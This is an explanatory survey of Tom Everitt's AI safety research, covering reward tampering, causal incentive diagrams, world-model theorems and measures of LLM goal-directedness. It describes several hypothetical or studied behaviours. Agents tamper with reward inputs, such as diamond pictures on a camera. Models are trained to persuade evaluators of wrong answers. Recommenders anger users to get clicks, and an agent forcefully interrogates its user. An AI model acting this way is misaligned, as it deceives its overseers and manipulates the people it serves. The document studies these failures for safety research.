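An ignorant agent accepts corrections but can't prepare for them. Everitt and colleagues therefore also consider agents that expect to learn more about their goal and can't gain by influencing what they will learn.

In *direct learning*, which includes CIRL, the agent treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact and what the user says as evidence about it. On the grid, an agent that trusts the user goes to them as soon as possible and then collects diamonds. It has no reason to falsify the evidence, just as a detective who wants the right culprit has no reason to plant fingerprints. But the designers have to specify how the evidence relates to the user's real wishes, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn this from data. If they get the relation wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

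A *counterfactual* agent avoids this difficulty. It predicts which reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy, and then maximises that function. In the example, the harmless policy is to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have chosen diamonds, so it collects diamonds. Predicting events that never happen can take a lot of computation. The agent may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy.

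Neither kind of agent gains by steering its teacher towards an easier goal, but both may have a strong enough incentive to get information that they use harmful means. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user. They also suggest making the agent ignorant of changes to the learning process itself, so that people can switch the process off if it goes wrong.

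### Tampering with what the reward function sees

An intact reward function can still receive false information. A self-driving car might exploit a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination, and then stop driving. In a second version of the grid, the reward depends on how many diamonds the agent sees in the goal area, and the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering its whole view with pictures and then walking to the goal.

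None of the earlier remedies prevents this, because the reward function stays intact. The incentive is weaker if the agent uses the same camera to find its way, since the pictures also block its view. If the reward function has its own camera, the pictures don't block the agent's view, so nothing discourages the agent from using them.

In principle, a reward function based on everything the agent has seen and done could solve the problem by rewarding only the exact sequence of moves that completes the task. Everitt and colleagues concede that this is of little use, because anyone who knew the sequence could program it directly.

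Bill Hibbard's more practical idea from 2012 was to base the reward on the agent's beliefs. An agent that has taped a picture to its lens sees a diamond, but its world model records that the picture is fake and that the real diamond is still where it was, so the agent gets no reward for the picture. For this to work, the agent's observations must reveal enough for it to form accurate beliefs about the task, and the reward function must be able to read those beliefs. One world model might record 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version might record the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that kept reading the old format would then reward the opposite of what the designers wanted. An agent might also get more reward by altering its world model, though the ignorant design removes that incentive too.

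An ignorant agent with belief-based rewards has no incentive to tamper in either way, provided the assumptions hold. This is the paper's most useful result because, although most of the ideas were older, nobody had set out so clearly what each one required. But Everitt and colleagues reach it by reasoning from diagrams, not by training agents. They also leave open how to specify a good reward function and whether a trained network will pursue the objective its designers gave it. Reading beliefs out of a large neural network is also hard, so the design is still far from something an engineer could build.

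### Experiments and later evidence

Two papers from November 2020 began the practical work. *REALab*, by Kumar, Jonathan Uesato, Richard Ngo, Everitt, Krakovna and others, describes a simulated 3D world in which the reward passes through physical objects. The distance between two blocks stores the reward's value, so an agent that bumps into a block changes it. Pushing one block corrupts only the next reading, while pushing the other corrupts all later ones. The authors acknowledged that there are far more ways to tamper in the real world.

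Uesato led the companion paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), which built on the decoupled feedback from Everitt's doctoral work. At each step the agent takes one action and asks the supervisor to judge a second, independently drawn action. If the first action knocks a block and produces a false "well done", the praise is credited to the second, so training doesn't single out the knock for reinforcement. The authors proved that this removes the incentive to tamper for a natural class of corruptions, and the method also worked in 3D environments where tampering was possible.

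Reward models are now common in language model training, and some of the resulting problems are similar to those Everitt described. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites work by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback made models more persuasive, so that evaluators accepted wrong answers more often. The survey classes this as reward hacking, a broader term that includes gaming. It resembles input tampering in that the evaluator is misled about the result, though the model need not have interfered with any part of the reward process.

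*Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a problem that the 2019 analysis would miss. If a model's better answers also tend to promote a brand or a political view, feedback that favours those answers can reinforce the promotion. The paper distinguishes this from Everitt's reward tampering because the distortion strengthens an unwanted behaviour rather than serving to maximise reward. The model also doesn't need to know that it is in training. Everitt's diagrams show what an agent could gain by influencing its reward, but here the feedback can go wrong even if the agent isn't trying to gain anything.

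## Research on incentives, world models and goal-directedness

Everitt and Ryan Carey, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, further developed the method behind the reward tampering paper. In his doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) recalls talking with Everitt at FHI in 2019 about Judea Pearl's causal models, which seemed like they "might speak to problems in AI safety". According to FHI, the two founded a working group on the subject in late 2020 with other researchers from Oxford and the University of Toronto.

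The group is called Causal Incentives. Everitt's regular co-authors on its papers include Eric Langlois, Lewis Hammond, James Fox, Matt MacDermott and Francis Rhys Ward, as well as Jonathan Richens and Sebastian Farquhar, both now at Google DeepMind. They have written about fairness, deception, intention and games, and released a free Python package for analysing the diagrams. By August 2022, Everitt was a senior researcher with a small team working on causal approaches to AGI safety (UCL ELLIS, 2022). On Bluesky, Everitt (2025) calls himself an AGI safety researcher at Google DeepMind and the leader of the working group.

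### Four kinds of incentive

The group's founding paper is *Agent Incentives* (2021), by Everitt, Carey, Langlois, Ortega and Legg. It defines four concepts and gives a test for each that needs only a causal influence diagram.

One of its examples is a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In this imaginary population, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the student's education and therefore the grade, and gender has no effect. A variable has *value of information* if the agent could do better by knowing the variable before deciding. There is a *response incentive* on a variable if, under every optimal policy, changing the variable would change the decision in some circumstances.

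A variable can have value of information without a response incentive, or the reverse. If a predictor already has an applicant's school as an input, adding race doesn't improve its predictions, so race has no value of information. But changing the applicant's race could change the school and therefore the prediction, so there is a response incentive on race. If the university withholds the school from the predictor, the response incentive disappears, but race would now improve the predictions, so it has value of information. Everitt and colleagues proved that if there is a response incentive on race, every optimal predictor is unfair in one standard sense, which is that changing an applicant's race would change the decision. In other settings designers want a response incentive, for example on a shutdown button.

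The remaining concepts concern influence, and the paper illustrates them with a system that recommends posts to a user to get as many clicks as possible. A variable has *value of control* if the agent could do better by setting it, even if the agent has no way to do so. An *instrumental control incentive* also requires that the agent be able to influence the variable. The user's original opinions have value of control because the system could get more clicks if it could set them. The system has an instrumental control incentive over the user's later opinions because it can change them through the posts it shows and so get more clicks.

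The graphical test is to look for a path of arrows, as in the vacuum cleaner example. Here a path leads from the posts to the user's later opinions and then to the clicks. The paper proves that no test that uses only the diagram can do better, because wherever there is such a path, some environment that fits the diagram creates the incentive.

In an invented example, a user currently clicks on 50 of every 100 calm posts and 40 of every 100 inflammatory ones, but seeing many inflammatory posts would change the user's opinions and make them angry enough to click on 70. A recommender that maximises clicks will therefore make the user angry. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts the original user would make. Calm posts then score 50 and inflammatory ones 40, so the recommender gains nothing by changing the user's opinions. This works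 only if the model accurately predicts the original user's behaviour. If it is trained on data from users whom earlier posts have already made angry, it will predict 70 clicks for inflammatory posts, and the recommender will again favour them.

### Objections to the diagrams

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a diagram can't show how strong an incentive is, and that diagrams are hard to use for causal relationships that change over time. They are less worried about designers leaving out arrows, since designers often know the important ones from having chosen the agent's objective and inputs. Designers would know about the arrow from clicks to reward for this reason, but they are less likely to know about the one from posts to opinions.

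In 2024, Carey judged the approach a success at organising safety problems that researchers had treated separately, but only a partial success in practice, because few people had used it in experiments. To build the safer recommender, designers need to know either how users' opinions would develop without the recommender or how the system represents its influence on them. User data can be expensive, and most leading systems don't use causal models. In a 2022 paper, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt reduced how much a recommender changed its users' preferences, but only in a toy model.

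Measuring the strength of an incentive is harder still, because the definitions compare worlds that can't both happen. The instrumental control incentive, for example, depends on how often someone would click on one set of posts while holding the opinions that a different set would have given them. Carey advises starting from a safety problem and using the diagrams where they help, instead of developing the diagrams and then looking for a use. He and Everitt had done this in a 2023 paper on switching an agent off. They found that the human overseer is safe if the agent is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant. These conditions depend on exactly how the agent responds, which a graph alone doesn't show.

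In online discussions, Everitt has said that the work is mainly meant to clarify concepts such as influence, incentives and agency, and that for this purpose it hardly matters whether practical algorithms for causal inference exist. This is a fair defence of the definitions, but it doesn't help an engineer who wants to audit a recommender system, the use Carey finds lacking.

Another doubt concerns the choice of variables. A person and a sensor may detect a purple cube by different procedures, so their reports of "purple cube" may refer to different variables. Everitt agrees that causality depends on a frame of reference in this way, but argues that once people agree on how to measure and set each variable, anyone who runs the same experiment will get the same distribution of results. He concedes that mismatches could matter for a superintelligence, and adds that ordinary language has the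 same weakness. His reply is convincing for cubes, but there is no agreed way to set the variables that safety researchers care most about, such as a user's opinions.

Anyone who draws a diagram of a system also has to decide which of its parts are agents. *Discovering Agents* (2023), by Zachary Kenton, Everitt and others, proposes a causal criterion, roughly that an agent is something that would behave differently if its actions had different consequences. Critics asked whether a spinal reflex qualifies. Everitt answered that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it gets its agency from evolution, as a thermostat gets its agency from its designers. He would like to define "proper agents", such as humans, that can adapt without anyone redesigning them.

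### What a robust agent has to know

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that, under certain conditions, capable systems must learn causal models. Where those conditions hold, the result somewhat weakens Carey's complaint that leading systems lack such models. The paper received an honourable mention for the outstanding paper award at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

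The theorem is about agents that must act well in a changed environment without retraining. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients. They proved that an agent that copes with a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, which describes what causes what and with what probabilities.

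The assumptions are demanding. The agent must handle interventions on every variable in the environment, and random mixtures of them, though it may know which intervention has happened. Its decision affects its score but not the environment, as when a program classifies images. The best decision must also depend on how the environment works, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to learn.

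The proof reconstructs the causal model from the agent's choices. For example, a doctor must decide, before examining a patient, whether to flag the patient as high risk. Missing a sick patient is three times as bad as a false alarm, so the doctor should flag patients when the chance of illness is above 1/4. An observer who doesn't know how common the illness is can work it out by asking what the doctor would do if there were some chance that a drug had cured everyone on the ward. If the doctor stops flagging patients when the probability of an unchanged ward drops below 5/8, the illness must affect 40% of patients, because 5/8 × 0.4 = 1/4.

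The observer can then look for causes. If a virus has reached everyone on the ward, the switching point might move to 1/2. That implies an illness rate of 50%, so the virus causes the illness. If a drug has given everyone a fever, the switching point stays at 5/8, so fever doesn't cause the illness, even though sick patients usually have one.

With enough questions of this kind, Richens and Everitt recover the causal graph and the probabilities for everything that influences the agent's score, including variables that the agent never observes. The method fails only in finely balanced environments that would almost never arise by chance. If the agent makes small mistakes, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to those mistakes, and the method may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model can work out the best decision after any of these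 changes.

Records of who had a fever and who was ill don't usually show which caused which. So an agent trained only on such records can't be robust to all the changes without some further assumption, however large its network.

Carey objected that real systems don't respond well to every possible change, so they may not have the full causal model. Even if they do, he added, it may be spread across millions of weights, where designers can't easily read it. Richens and Everitt expected that agents robust to fewer changes would still reveal part of the model. They also expected the theorem to extend to agents whose actions affect the environment, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper on that case.

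### From new environments to new goals

Everitt also co-authored *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), first titled *General agents need world models*. The paper keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. This time the agent's actions affect the environment, and the agent sees all of it. The environment has a finite number of states, its transition probabilities don't change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

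The theorem is that anyone who can give a sufficiently capable agent goals and observe its choices can recover an approximate world model from those choices. A world model here means the probability that each action, in each state, leads to each possible next state. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between sequences. The agent is capable enough if, on every goal of up to n steps, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, where δ is its failure rate.

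Suppose a robot can press a button that sometimes opens a door. An observer tells it to press the button ten times and lets it choose between two goals, having the door open at most r times or having it open more than r times. The robot's actions reveal which goal it pursues, and a competent robot pursues the more likely one. If it aims for "more than r" when r is 6 but "at most r" when r is 7, the button must open the door between about 65% and 74% of the time. The observer can narrow this range by asking for more presses.

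If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the recovered value is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, an ideal agent on goals of up to 101 steps gives an error of at most about 0.07. The same limit holds for an agent that succeeds half as often as the ideal one, if it can handle goals of up to 201 steps. Even an unreliable agent must therefore know its environment well if it can pursue long enough goals. But an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a world model, because it only has to know which action is best.

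The 2025 theorem requires less causal knowledge than the 2024 one. For example, a room's temperature and its thermometer reading may change in the same time step. To plan, an agent needs to know how likely each combination of temperature and reading is after each action, but those probabilities don't show whether the temperature drives the reading or the reverse. The agent needs to know the direction only if it must cope with someone tampering with the thermometer. Everitt called this "a causal hierarchy, but for agency and agent capabilities", in which adapting to new environments takes more causal knowledge than taking on new goals.

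The theorem's conclusion follows largely from its assumption, so it doesn't prove that today's chatbots understand the world. The choices in the proof are in effect bets on the environment's probabilities, and an agent that bets well on them unsurprisingly knows what they are. The more important question is whether agents that are general in the everyday sense come close to meeting the assumption. Richens and colleagues tested this in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every goal length they tried, their agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about it. They still recovered its world model with a low average error, which shrank as the agent learned to handle longer goals. This result is encouraging, but an environment with 20 states is very small.

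The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan. It covers only environments that the agent can see completely, a restriction that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) set out to remove.

The method is useful for safety because it needs only the agent's behaviour. An auditor could in principle recover what a system knows without access to its weights, and use that to check its plans. The recovered model would also become more accurate as the system became more capable, which is when people would need it most. This partly addresses Carey's worry about knowledge scattered over millions of weights, but Richens and colleagues leave developing a method that works for large systems to future work.

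### Separating ability from effort

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) measured how far language models use their abilities in pursuit of a given goal. Researchers had often measured goal-directedness by success at a task, which does not distinguish a model that lacks the necessary abilities from one that does not fully use them.

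They split a task into subtasks, test the model on each subtask alone, and use the results to simulate how well it would do on the whole task if it made full use of its abilities. Its score is

(actual result − random result) / (full-ability result − random result).

A score of 1 means that a model fully uses its abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each reading is noisy. Random choices give an average tower of 15 cm. If a model can measure well enough to build towers of 17 cm but builds towers of 16 cm, it scores (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it fully uses the ability it has.

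Another task gives the heights and asks for two towers as close to equal in height as possible, which takes reasoning but no measuring. A third adds building, with a 20% chance that an action goes wrong and a 20% chance that an irrelevant Wikipedia passage interrupts the model. The last task combines the others. In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks.

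Most of the models were not fully goal-directed, particularly when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor tower without taking any. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified tower but did no better than other models when it also had to plan, which lowered its goal-directedness score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities.

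The researchers tested whether the results were due to long conversations, which can make language models perform worse. They led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the same work themselves, so length did not fully explain the results. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat but did not eliminate the gap. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable trait, at least for stacking blocks.

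Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one kind of environment and measured only how far models pursue the goal in the prompt. Companies may train models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing brevity instead. The team also left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies. All eight models tested are now old, so the method will probably stay useful longer than the scores.

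*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of goal-directed behaviour. Everitt and colleagues use subtasks to address this problem, but the approach works only if the model can see how to combine them. They found from the logs that the models nearly always could, though some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. The 2026 study adds another kind of evidence by looking for information about the goal in the model's internal activations.

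Developers could also misuse a measure of goal-directedness by training models to score higher on it. Strongly goal-directed systems are the most likely to use harmful means to reach an end. Everitt and colleagues argue that developers already have plenty of reasons to make models more goal-directed, and that the benefit of a clear understanding of the risk outweighs the risk the measure adds.

### Recent work and views

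Rohin Shah worked on the goal-directedness study and was lead author of the 2025 safety plan to which Everitt contributed. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar describe a safety team that has moved towards putting its methods into production. Its short section "Causal Alignment" covers the 2025 theorem and the evaluations of goal-directedness. The aim is to develop them into a general theory of "behavioural interpretability", which would infer an agent's beliefs and goals from what it does, and into practical tools for AI agents.

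Everitt has also argued that research on the foundations of agency should pay more attention to human agency and less to artificial agency. He thinks that preserving and enhancing people's agency is an important goal, and that people can lose agency when their values change. He regards such a change as a form of self-modification, which he studied in artificial agents as a doctoral student. The recommender that makes its users angry is an example, except that it changes its users' goals to its own benefit.
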